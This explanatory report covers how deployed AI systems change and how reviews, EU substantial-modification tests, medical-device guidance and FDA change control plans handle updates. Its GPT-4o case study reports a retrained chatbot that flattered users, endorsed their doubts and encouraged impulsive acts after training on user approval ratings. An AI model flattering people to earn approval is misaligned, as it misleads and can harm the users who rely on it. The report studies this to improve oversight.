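# Checklists, review templates and accountability for AI systems that change after deployment

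## How deployed AI systems change, and what a review normally checks

In a review of an AI system, the reviewer decides from evidence whether the system is fit for a stated use. The reviewer may be the company that built the system, a buyer, a regulator or an independent auditor. The evidence usually comes from tests of one version, run before anyone relies on it. Systems then change in use. A developer retrains the model on newer data, a supplier swaps the underlying model, a product team rewrites the instructions, or the system is used with people and documents unlike those in the test set. Anuj Tyagi, an engineer who has run such systems, concluded in *The Biggest AI Governance Risks Begin After Deployment* (2026) that approval shows only that a system met expectations under set conditions at one moment.

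This report uses two terms from the European Union's AI Act. The provider supplies an AI system under its own name, and the deployer uses it in its own work. A hospital that buys software to predict sepsis is a deployer, and so is an employer that buys software to rank applicants. A third company often supplies the general-purpose model on which the provider's product runs.

### Locked and adaptive systems

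The usual terms for how deployed AI systems change come from medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguished "locked" from "adaptive" algorithms. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined two-stage process. It first learns, for example from new cases added to its training data, and then updates when the new version goes into service. The same input may therefore produce different outputs before and after an update. The FDA treated the two types as ends of a spectrum, and the devices it had authorised by then were typically locked.

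A locked system is better defined as one that gives the same distribution of outputs for the same input until someone releases a new version. Requiring the same result every time is too strict for much current software, because generative models commonly draw their answers at random from a range of likely ones, so an unchanged model can reply differently to identical requests. Cobbaert's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 textbook chapter on medical software, adds that a user can change a locked system's results by moving its operating point. For example, airport staff who screen travellers for tuberculosis might set the software to catch more cases, even though this also causes more false alarms.

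The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use. Because the definition says "may", the guidelines treat adaptiveness as optional, so a system that never learns after release can still be an AI system under the Act.

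That legal sense leaves out changes that people make, which are most of the changes described below. The wider sense is more useful for a reviewer. In that sense, a system is adaptive if its behaviour can change after deployment, through its own learning or through updates made to it. Many generative models are locked between releases but adaptive over their lives.

### Six ways in which behaviour changes

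The baseline is the assessed version of a system, which a reviewer compares with later versions. To tell whether the system still matches its baseline, the reviewer has to know what could have changed, who changed it and where the changes are recorded.

| Change | Who decides | What records it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The provider, release by release | A version number, with the data and test results behind it | Yes, if the provider kept the old version |
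| Online learning | The provider sets limits beforehand; nobody approves each step | Saved states and an audit trail, if the provider built them | Only back to a saved state or the factory setting |
| An agent's memory and tools | The user, the developer or the agent itself | The memory store, the tool list, the session log | Developers can delete entries and tools, but not actions already taken |
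| Prompts, settings and safeguards | A product team at the provider or deployer | The configuration and its change history | Usually, and fast |
| Replacement of the underlying model | The supplier | The supplier's changelog and retirement notices | The supplier can; the deployer can only while the old model is on offer |
| Drift | Nobody | Nothing, unless someone measures it | No; people can only adjust the system to it |

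Retraining is the most familiar and best documented kind of change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers update the models in its chatbot ChatGPT by testing many small adjustments separately, then combining them into one candidate model and evaluating it. An update to GPT-4o, fully released on 25 April 2025, made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI saw the problem within two days, changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began a rollback, or return to the previous version, on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

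With online learning, there may be no release to roll back. Cobbaert gives the example of software that sets the dose of a Parkinson's drug and keeps learning as the patient's disease progresses. The manufacturer sets limits in advance, and the model can change within them without anyone's approval. In another arrangement, a clinician or service engineer inspects each new state of the model before it reaches patients and can restore an earlier one. Cobbaert also distinguishes global change, in which every copy follows a central model, from local change, in which each copy learns from its own site. After a year of local change, hospitals using the same product may each be running a different system.

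AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling other software, can change while their model stays fixed. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since 30 October 2026 developers have been able to replace an agent's whole tool list in the middle of a session, and some replacements take effect the next time the agent calls its model. Between one step and the next, an agent that could only read a calendar can gain the ability to send mail. Researchers have studied stored memory less. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI reported that users' saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

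Changes to prompts and settings look minor and can matter a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints about its coding assistant in March and April 2026 to three such changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to cut delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it shipped an efficiency measure meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the assistant lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. The fix came on 10 April.
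- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to hold down the length of replies. The line had passed weeks of internal tests. A broader set of evaluations then included one with a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

The interface other developers use to reach the same models was unaffected throughout. An auditor who had recorded only the model's name would have found nothing wrong, which is a good reason to record the prompt, settings and tool list in the baseline too. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on every change to this product's system prompt.

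A deployer has least control when the supplier changes the model. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" always points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company introduced the name on 28 May 2026 and had pointed it at newer models three times by 7 October. It recommends other models for production use, but a model with a fixed name can also change. On 25 September, OpenAI repaired a fault in how two models read images and kept their names. This improvement made earlier test results out of date, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

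Suppliers also retire fixed versions. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It retires customers' fine-tuned versions at the same time as their base model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. It has also committed to keeping the weights of its released models, the numbers that make up a trained model, for as long as the company exists. The supplier can therefore reverse a retirement, but the deployer can't, so a rollback plan that names a retired model won't work. Anjella Shirkhanloo, a company privacy counsel writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends contract clauses that oblige suppliers to disclose model updates. Without such a clause, a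 deployer may learn of a change only from its effects.

Drift happens without any change to the system. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a hospital begins to serve an older population. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. Tyagi's example of a company assistant that answers questions about internal procedures fits concept drift. The policy team issues a new procedure but the old document stays in the index, so the assistant keeps giving the old answer, fluently and with a source, even though it is now wrong. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, warns that outputs can become steadily less accurate in this way "even though the model(s) have not changed". Version control cannot detect drift because the version stays the same, so someone has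 to compare outputs with outcomes.

### Checklists, templates, audits and who answers for them

A checklist works when the items to confirm are known and each has a yes or no answer, but it does not cover anything left off the list. Tyagi describes an assistant that moved from one cloud platform to another. The services ran, response times were acceptable and there were no major errors, so the assistant might have passed a standard migration checklist. But the new platform processed documents slightly differently, and the assistant found weaker evidence for its answers to specialised questions.

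Unlike a checklist, a review template is a form that requires evidence and a decision: what changed, which tests the team ran, how the results compared with the baseline, and who accepts the remaining risk. Where a checklist might record only "bias tested: yes", a template would require the groups compared, the error rate for each, and a signature.

The signature matters only within an accountability structure, which settles who may approve a system, who may stop it and who answers for it afterwards. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, its formal evaluations looked good and a small trial group liked the new model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No pre-release test measured sycophancy. The people deciding knew about the testers' concerns, but the testers had no authority to stop the launch, and the company released the model. OpenAI later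 called that the wrong decision and undertook to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

Templates and checklists are tools within a larger set of checks. Assurance, the broadest term, covers any process that gives grounds for confidence in a claim. Testing is part of assurance and measures behaviour directly. In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines it against stated criteria. Auditors can be internal or external to the organisation that did the work. In certification, a body attests that a product, or an organisation's way of working, meets a published standard. The AI Act's conformity assessment is a related check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. Depending on the system, either the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment.

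*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes how a bank combines several of these for a model that decides on credit limit increases. The analytics team writes a short document called a model card. It covers whether the training data are complete, recent and balanced, how the team will detect drift, how scores turn into decisions (especially close to the threshold), and whether the model disadvantages particular groups. An independent model-risk unit reviews the card with experts in credit and regulation. The model goes live only after internal audit verifies that everyone followed the steps.

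The tests assess the model, the risk unit examines the tests, and internal audit examines the procedure. A clean audit of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the model is good, and even weaker once the model has changed. A bank in the same article checked the model's behaviour directly. Before launch, its risk team ran 100 existing client files through the new model, and relationship managers compared the recommendations with their own judgement. The bank repeated such samples periodically after launch.

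### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Evidence about version 1 supports a claim about version 2 only if something connects the two. Suppose version 1 classified 940 of 1,000 test cases correctly, and a reviewer runs both versions on the same cases and finds that they disagree on 20. Version 2 must then have classified between 920 and 960 correctly, because each disagreement changes the number of correct answers by at most one. In general, if two versions disagree on a share *d* of a set of cases, their accuracies on that set differ by at most *d*. The reviewer can count disagreements without knowing the correct answers.

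The argument holds only for the cases in the set, so it does not cover a population that has since drifted. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because two replies can differ in wording but agree in substance, or have similar wording but differ in substance. And 20 disagreements may all affect the same small group of people, in which case the overall figure would not show the harm to that group.

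Other connections are possible, and five approaches to reviewing adaptive systems each rely on a different one:

- A reviewer approves one version and examines each significant change afresh; the AI Act's trigger is a "substantial modification", on which *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue practical guidelines.
- A reviewer accepts a set of future changes in advance, with limits and tests, and the provider makes changes inside that change envelope without asking again.
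- An outside body certifies the organisation's management system, meaning its documented policies, roles and procedures, and named people answer for what the organisation releases.
- The provider or deployer measures the system continuously while it runs, and a review trigger, which is a stated event or measured value, obliges someone to reassess it.
- Outside auditors return to examine the system repeatedly, at set intervals or after particular events.

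## Approving one version and reviewing each significant change again

The simplest way to review a system that changes is to have each approval cover one version. A reviewer tests that version, accepts or rejects it, and reviews the system again when someone makes a significant change.

The main argument for this approach is that test results are evidence about the version tested and may not apply after a significant change. Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis alarm on 3,000 patients and finds no dangerous errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent cases would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the alarm makes fewer than one dangerous error per 1,000 patients. If the vendor retrains the model a month later, the hospital has no comparable figure for the new version until someone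 tests it on suitable cases or shows that it behaves like the old one.

A second argument is that developers often can't tell which behaviours a change will affect. Anthropic's instruction to shorten its coding assistant's replies passed weeks of internal tests before a broader set of evaluations revealed a drop in performance. The person who made a change also usually wants it released, so a fresh review gives someone else a chance to reject it. Each signature then refers to a specific version with its own test record, and the provider can return to that version if the next one goes wrong.

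Few organisations could repeat a full review after every bug fix, so this approach depends on a threshold that separates significant changes from routine ones.

### The European Union's test

The AI Act calls a change above its threshold a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, leads a provider through four questions:

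1. Is the system high-risk, and is it already on the market or in service? High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses in eight areas, such as employment and education.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) applies this exception to systems that keep learning after release.
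3. Does the change affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems? These cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among other things.
4. Does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

An unplanned change is substantial if the answer to either of the last two questions is yes. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, because the modified system legally counts as a new one. If a customer or another outside party made the change, that party may take on the provider's duties.

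The third question is hard to answer because the legal wording is that compliance "is affected", which does not obviously mean "made worse". Retraining that improves accuracy for older patients, for example, also affects how well a system meets the accuracy requirement. Drawing on their experience as compliance professionals, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) complained in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the definition is vague and leaves businesses unsure of their duties.

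Older product law offers some help. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding 2022 notice on EU product rules, sets three criteria for when a changed product counts as new, and all three must hold:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
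- Someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that step.

Under the second criterion, an update that only makes a product safer is not substantial, but Article 3(23) contains no such condition. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), traces the AI Act's concept to this older test. It suggests that official guidance should base the assessment on whether a change "significantly" affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. That would bring the two tests closer together.

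The *Blue Guide* also exempts whoever changes a product from repeating tests or writing new documents for aspects the change doesn't affect, but they must demonstrate which aspects those are. This is easy when a vendor redesigns the login page of a sepsis alarm. It is much harder when the vendor retrains the model, because retraining can adjust all of its weights, so nobody can point to a part that stayed the same. Usually the only way to show that an aspect is unaffected is to rerun the old tests on it. For a trained model, the rule therefore reduces paperwork and costly trials with people more than it reduces automated testing.

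CERRE applies the EU test to a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Only the first change below has a fairly clear answer.

| Change to the hiring system | How the test applies |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, adds appraisal and attendance data, and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Probably substantial, if the first assessment did not anticipate the new purpose, data and function |
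| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Depends on whether wider use within the same listed area alters the assessed purpose |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Depends on whether performance shifts between demographic groups, and by how much |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Risk may shift although the code and training data stay the same |
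| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such a replacement |

The last four are ordinary events for a hiring tool. A provider that wants to classify them today has to rely on its own reading of the law.

### Guidelines still awaited, and later dates

Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice on an EU website, announced in January that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification, which *Article 96* requires, as forthcoming, and no published version had been found by early December. The Commission did publish draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and took comments on them until 23 June.

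An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, must comply by 2 December 2027. Systems that fall under product regulation, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Since the high-risk duties do not yet apply, regulators have no record of decisions under Article 43(4) to show providers which changes require a new assessment.

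### How medical device makers sort a change

Medical device regulators have also had to decide which software changes count as significant, and CERRE recommends their method as a model. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), usually called MDCG 2020-3, uses flowcharts and examples to classify changes. The group is made up of EU member state representatives, and its guidance is not binding.

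The guidance covers only "legacy" devices, which manufacturers may keep selling under the EU's older device rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to the design or intended purpose loses that permission and must meet the newer, stricter regulation.

The manufacturer first checks whether the change is a corrective action that a national authority has already accepted. If it is, the change is not significant. Otherwise the manufacturer works through separate charts for intended purpose, design, software, materials and sterilisation, where they apply. A "significant" result on any chart makes the change significant.

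Changes of purpose are fairly easy to classify. Adding a patient group, medical condition or type of user is significant, while removing one is not. Extending a sepsis alarm from adults to children is therefore a significant change, even if the code stays the same. The AI Act may be stricter about narrowing a system's purpose, because its definition covers any modification of the assessed purpose. CERRE interprets that definition as applying whether the purpose is broadened or narrowed.

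The software chart has five questions, and a yes to any of them makes the change significant:

1. Is there a new operating system or component, or a major change to one?
2. Is there a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a change of an algorithm?
3. Does an automatic control loop replace input that a user had to give?
4. Is there a new user interface, medical feature, connection to other systems or way of presenting data?
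5. Does the change worsen the balance of benefit and risk?

In the examples accompanying the chart, bug fixes that restore the original specification, security updates and reductions in delay are not significant, provided the balance of benefit and risk does not worsen. A new interface language is not significant either. A move from keyboard to touchscreen is significant, and so is a new way of showing medical data that could lead a doctor to treat a patient differently.

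For AI, the second question matters most, but the chart and the examples do not quite agree on it. Under the chart, any change to an algorithm is significant. Under the text, an algorithm change is significant only if it affects how the device works or is controlled and may alter the diagnosis or treatment. The text lists an algorithm change that affects neither diagnosis nor treatment as minor. None of the software examples involves retraining. A strict reader of the chart would count every retrained model as a changed algorithm, while a reader of the text would ask whether any patient might now get a different diagnosis. Only the second reading is practical for a model retrained every quarter, but it requires evidence from a case-by-case comparison of the two versions' outputs.

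The manufacturer answers these questions itself and keeps a written justification for the authorities. When in doubt, it should consult its notified body, an outside organisation that checks products against EU law. The company that would pay for a new review is therefore the first to decide whether it needs one. The written justification is the main safeguard against a self-serving decision, so a review template should require reasons for any "not significant" decision.

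Makers of medical AI will have to run two tests, because a "significant change" under device law and a "substantial modification" under the AI Act are separate concepts. *MDCG 2025-6*, a commentary by the consultancy OpenRegulatory on later guidance from the same group, advises manufacturers to build both tests into their change control. A single assessment can still cover both laws. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* explains that a notified body carries out that assessment for most medical AI.

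### How software makers judge a security update

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected hardware and software, uses almost the same definition of substantial modification as the AI Act. The European Commission adopted guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is non-binding and includes 67 practical examples, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Incident-reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations will apply from 11 December 2027.

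The method starts from the original risk assessment. CERRE, working from the draft, lists four things for a manufacturer to consider about an update:

- Does it open a new route for attack, such as an extra interface or a dependence on an outside service?
- Does it make a new kind of attack possible?
- Does it make a known attack more likely?
- Does it make the consequences of a known attack worse?

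If an answer is yes and the original assessment did not cover that risk, the update is probably substantial. The size of an update is a poor guide to whether it is substantial. A "remember me" option needs little code, but it stores login tokens that a thief could steal. Adding group chat to a messaging app is a much larger change, but it may not be substantial if the maker assessed its risks before the first release.

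Security updates usually fall below the threshold, but under the final text even a security update may be substantial if it changes the product's purpose or brings new or increased risks that nobody foresaw, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Examples include an update that materially alters data flows or adds an interface outsiders can reach. By that standard, a provider that lets an installed AI assistant send email as well as read a calendar would have to reassess it, unless the first assessment already covered sending email.

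A substantially modified product counts as a new product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that, as in the *Blue Guide*, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. The maker must keep the risk assessment and technical documents up to date whether or not a change is substantial. This duty is sensible to copy because it also leaves a record of small changes.

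AI reviewers can borrow only part of the law's approach, for two reasons. The law generally doesn't cover software that runs only on the supplier's servers, which is how many people use AI assistants. Its four questions are also about attackers, so a hiring model could become less fair after retraining without raising a concern under any of them.

### Banks and aircraft

Bank supervisors applied similar thinking to statistical models well before the AI Act. In guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to validate their models and any material changes to them, and to review each model at least once a year to check whether the existing validation was still sufficient. Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, published its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline expressly covers AI and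 machine learning, and the depth of review depends on how risky the model is.

The yearly review fills a gap in the EU test, which requires "a change to an AI system" (Article 3(23)). If drift makes a sepsis alarm less accurate, there has been no modification on the plain wording, so there is no new conformity assessment. The AI Act relies on the provider's monitoring to catch the problem. With a yearly review, someone would check the alarm again in any case.

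Aviation regulators have been more cautious about systems that learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models whose training is finished at the time of approval and excludes learning during operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's AI safety roadmap, also from 2024, separates "learned" systems, which are fixed when they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. A manufacturer can still improve a learned system by releasing a new version, which someone can test before it is used in flight.

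### A fresh review that missed the fault

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful test of this approach because the company reviewed the new version. The AI Act's procedure would not have applied, since a general-purpose chatbot is not in itself a high-risk system. But OpenAI followed a similar process of its own, running a new set of tests on the updated model before deciding to release it.

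OpenAI's account of the episode describes several layers of review:

- Automated evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff held conversations with the model and judged whether it behaved as it should.
- Safety tests looked for harmful answers, including answers to people who might be suicidal or asking about their health.
- For models that might bring new dangers, further tests covered risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
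- A small share of users received the new model, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

None of these layers measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

A reviewer who looked at the nature of the change could have known to check for sycophancy. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People often like agreement, so a model trained partly on approval might well learn to flatter. OpenAI later judged that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The user trial could not show whether the model had become sycophantic, because it too measured what people liked, and a model that had learned to please its users would be expected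 to do well in it.

A review form with the question "what does this change reward, and how could the model earn that reward badly?" would have pointed reviewers towards a test for flattery, which repeating the standard tests did not do. Similarly, Orrick reports that under the Cyber Resilience guidance, manufacturers may not simply repeat unchanged tests at intervals, and must regularly check whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different ones.

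Besides letting concerns about behaviour block a launch, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each release and weigh testers' impressions alongside the measurements. It planned to add evaluations for sycophancy, improve its tests of whether a model follows the company's published principles, and offer some new versions first to volunteers who would give feedback. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It concluded that no launch is small, and said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

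The episode suggests that reviewers should start from what changed and choose tests to match, rather than treat a new version as safe to release once it has passed the same tests as its predecessor. It also shows why distinct versions are useful. OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because the earlier model was still available.

### Decay and delay

Critics object that an unchanged model gets worse as conditions change, and that a company may leave it unchanged if updating it would require a new review. In a paper, CERRE warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage providers and deployers from improving their systems, and argues that routine changes should normally not count as substantial. The worry is reasonable, but the paper includes no measurements of delayed or abandoned updates. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other companies supported or contributed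 to the series that includes the paper, and such companies would benefit from a narrow reading. CERRE states that the work is academically independent.

The rules for older medical devices protect patients from untested changes and also give manufacturers an incentive to make no changes. A manufacturer can keep selling an unchanged product under its old certificate, perhaps until the end of 2028, but may need approval under the stricter regulation before switching to a better algorithm.

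Whether a review is worth the delay depends on numbers that a reviewer can at least estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that an improved sepsis alarm would catch ten more cases a week than the current one. A four-week review would lead to about 40 missed cases. Suppose also that one update in 20 has a serious fault, that such a fault would cause 400 missed cases before anyone noticed, and that the review finds half of these faults. On average, the review would prevent 0.05 × 0.5 × 400 = 10 missed cases, so it would do more harm than good. If the same review took two days, it would lead to about three missed cases and still prevent ten.

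The example suggests that reviews should be faster and that their depth should match the danger. The *Blue Guide* already allows a company to reuse old evidence where it still applies, and the medical device guidance exempts bug fixes and accepted corrective actions. A provider can also prepare its test cases, reviewers and criteria before an update is ready, so that a review takes days instead of weeks. Some test cases should be new at each review, because developers may gradually tune the model to cases that are used every time.

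How soon a fault would be noticed matters just as much. OpenAI discovered the flattery quickly, which limited the harm from a bad release. A hospital might need months of patient records to learn that a retrained alarm misses more cases in one group, and an employer may never learn that its system rejected good applicants. Review before release is more valuable in those settings, even when it holds back an update that turns out to be an improvement.

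## Approving a plan for future changes in advance

A regulator can review a set of updates before the manufacturer makes them, so that each update does not have to wait for its own outside review. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects, the tests each must pass and the harm each could do. If the regulator accepts this plan together with the product, the manufacturer can release the changes it covers directly to users. The FDA calls this document a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP.

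The main argument for such plans is that the manufacturer waits for approval once instead of before every planned change. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found a median of 162 days between submission and clearance. A manufacturer that retrains its model every quarter would have the next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one. For the improved sepsis alarm in the earlier example, a wait of 162 days would mean about 230 missed cases. The median is for whole devices, and a review limited to one change may be faster.

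A plan also commits the manufacturer to its measures and pass marks before it trains the new version, so it can't choose them later to suit the results. In this respect, a plan can be stricter than a fresh review, which the manufacturer may request after seeing how the new version performs.

Approving changes in advance also saves regulators work. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 53,315 supplements (applications to change an approved device) for 1,678 high-risk devices up to the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. These figures are only indirect evidence about AI, because they cover high-risk devices of every kind and none of the AI devices authorised in 2024 was in that class.

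The manufacturer must still run the tests, produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, and keep it on file. Under the plan, the agency no longer examines that evidence before release, so the quality of the plan matters a great deal.

### The three parts of a US plan

The FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, replacing a December 2024 text of the same name. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August version, describes the same three parts, limits and six example devices that the December text contains.

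The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. A manufacturer submits its plan with an application to sell the device. The application may be a 510(k), which shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a De Novo request for a new type of device, or a premarket approval application for a high-risk device. The FDA reviews the device and the plan together. If the manufacturer can't fix the plan's faults, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

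The second part of a plan, the modification protocol, has four components. The right-hand column below gives each item as a question that a reviewer in any field could use.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, the performance expected afterwards and how often updates will come | Is each change specific enough to test? |
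| Protocol: data management | How staff will collect and label new data, decide the right answer for each case, and keep test cases away from developers | Do the test cases resemble the people who will use or depend on the system? |
| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what starts retraining: a quantity of new data, measured drift or a date | Could retraining alter something that the plan treats as fixed? |
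| Protocol: performance evaluation | The study design, measures, statistical tests and pass marks | Would a version that got worse for one group fail? |
| Protocol: update procedures | How updates reach users, what the manufacturer tells them, how it monitors results and when it would roll back | Can users tell which version produced a result? |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the combined effect of all | Does a test cover every risk on the list? |

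The FDA suggests a traceability table that links each planned change, listed in rows, to the protocol's four components, listed in columns. If a change has no test, a reviewer can quickly spot the empty cell.

In the performance evaluation, the manufacturer compares a new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. It tests the features it meant to improve and any others the change might have damaged. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

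An exception that lets a manufacturer repeat a failed test is reasonable when, say, someone loaded a corrupted file, but the manufacturer could also use it to keep testing until the version passes. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing each time, three independent attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to about 14%. A review template should therefore record every attempt and the reason for each repeat.

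The update procedures include some easily forgotten questions, such as whether a hospital can decline an update. Another is whether the manufacturer will run old patient data, if available, through the new version and tell users about clinically important differences. Without such a notice, a doctor might mistake a change in the software for a change in the patient's condition.

### Which changes fall outside a plan

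By law, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for) to be unsuitable for a plan, because it would find their safety hard to judge in advance. It may accept a few, such as naming an additional device that works with the software. A plan should contain a limited number of specific, testable changes. Minor changes that don't need a submission don't belong in the plan, and the manufacturer just documents them.

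The guidance illustrates these limits with invented devices, five of which appear here.

| Device | Change inside its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects the onset of instability | Retraining reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | The manufacturer wants to claim that the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins |
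| Skin-lesion software for clinicians | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition, at the sites where it applies | The same retraining, but with a different method of deciding the right answers |
| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs as well |
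| Ultrasound aid for shoulder scans | Better detection of abnormalities | A new claim of better performance in some children |

The monitor's new ability is an improvement, but the plan has no agreed method for testing predictions, so nobody has settled what would count as good enough. The plan does include the change to the ventilator software, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because it could not follow the protocol.

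To decide whether a change can go ahead, the manufacturer works through two steps:

1. Check whether the description of modifications lists the change. If it does not, the usual rules for device changes apply, and these may or may not require a new submission.
2. Check whether the work followed the protocol and met its criteria. If it did not, the manufacturer will in most cases need a new submission.

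The manufacturer can release a change that passes both steps once it has documented the change. Releasing a change that departs from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too. The plan is also tied to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it, and FDA staff explained that a manufacturer who makes a significant change outside the plan must submit the plan again with the modified device. The new submission summarises the updates already made, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The agency may never examine the results behind a particular update unless an inspection or a complaint prompts it to.

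### Updates that install themselves or differ by site

The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically and updates that people approve. The FDA has promised only to "consider" plans for automatic updates, weighing the device's benefits and risks and the agency's experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software may change.

Automatic updates need different evidence from updates that people release, because people can test each version before releasing it. When a device updates itself, either the software must run the acceptance test and block any version that fails, or the manufacturer must show in advance that every state the limits allow is safe enough. In Cobbaert's example of Parkinson's dosing software, a limit on the dose would prevent the largest errors but would not show that the doses within the limit were right for a particular patient.

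For updates that differ by site, the manufacturer must also describe the local conditions that justify a difference, and the labelling should tell users about changes specific to their site. Small numbers of patients make these updates hard to test. Suppose a hospital has 40 patients with the relevant condition and the local version classifies 36 of them correctly. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%, so the manufacturer could not rule out a drop from a baseline of 90% to 80%. It would have to pool data from similar sites, wait for more cases or restrict how much each local version may change.

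### Whether European law already has an equivalent

Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains an exception, similar to a PCCP, for changes that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment. Experts disagree about whether it amounts to a European equivalent. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes PCCPs as a mechanism that the AI Act already allows. Carvalho and colleagues paraphrase the same exception but find it too vague to guide a manufacturer. They write that updates in the EU may require new conformity assessments, while US PCCPs allow updates without a full resubmission.

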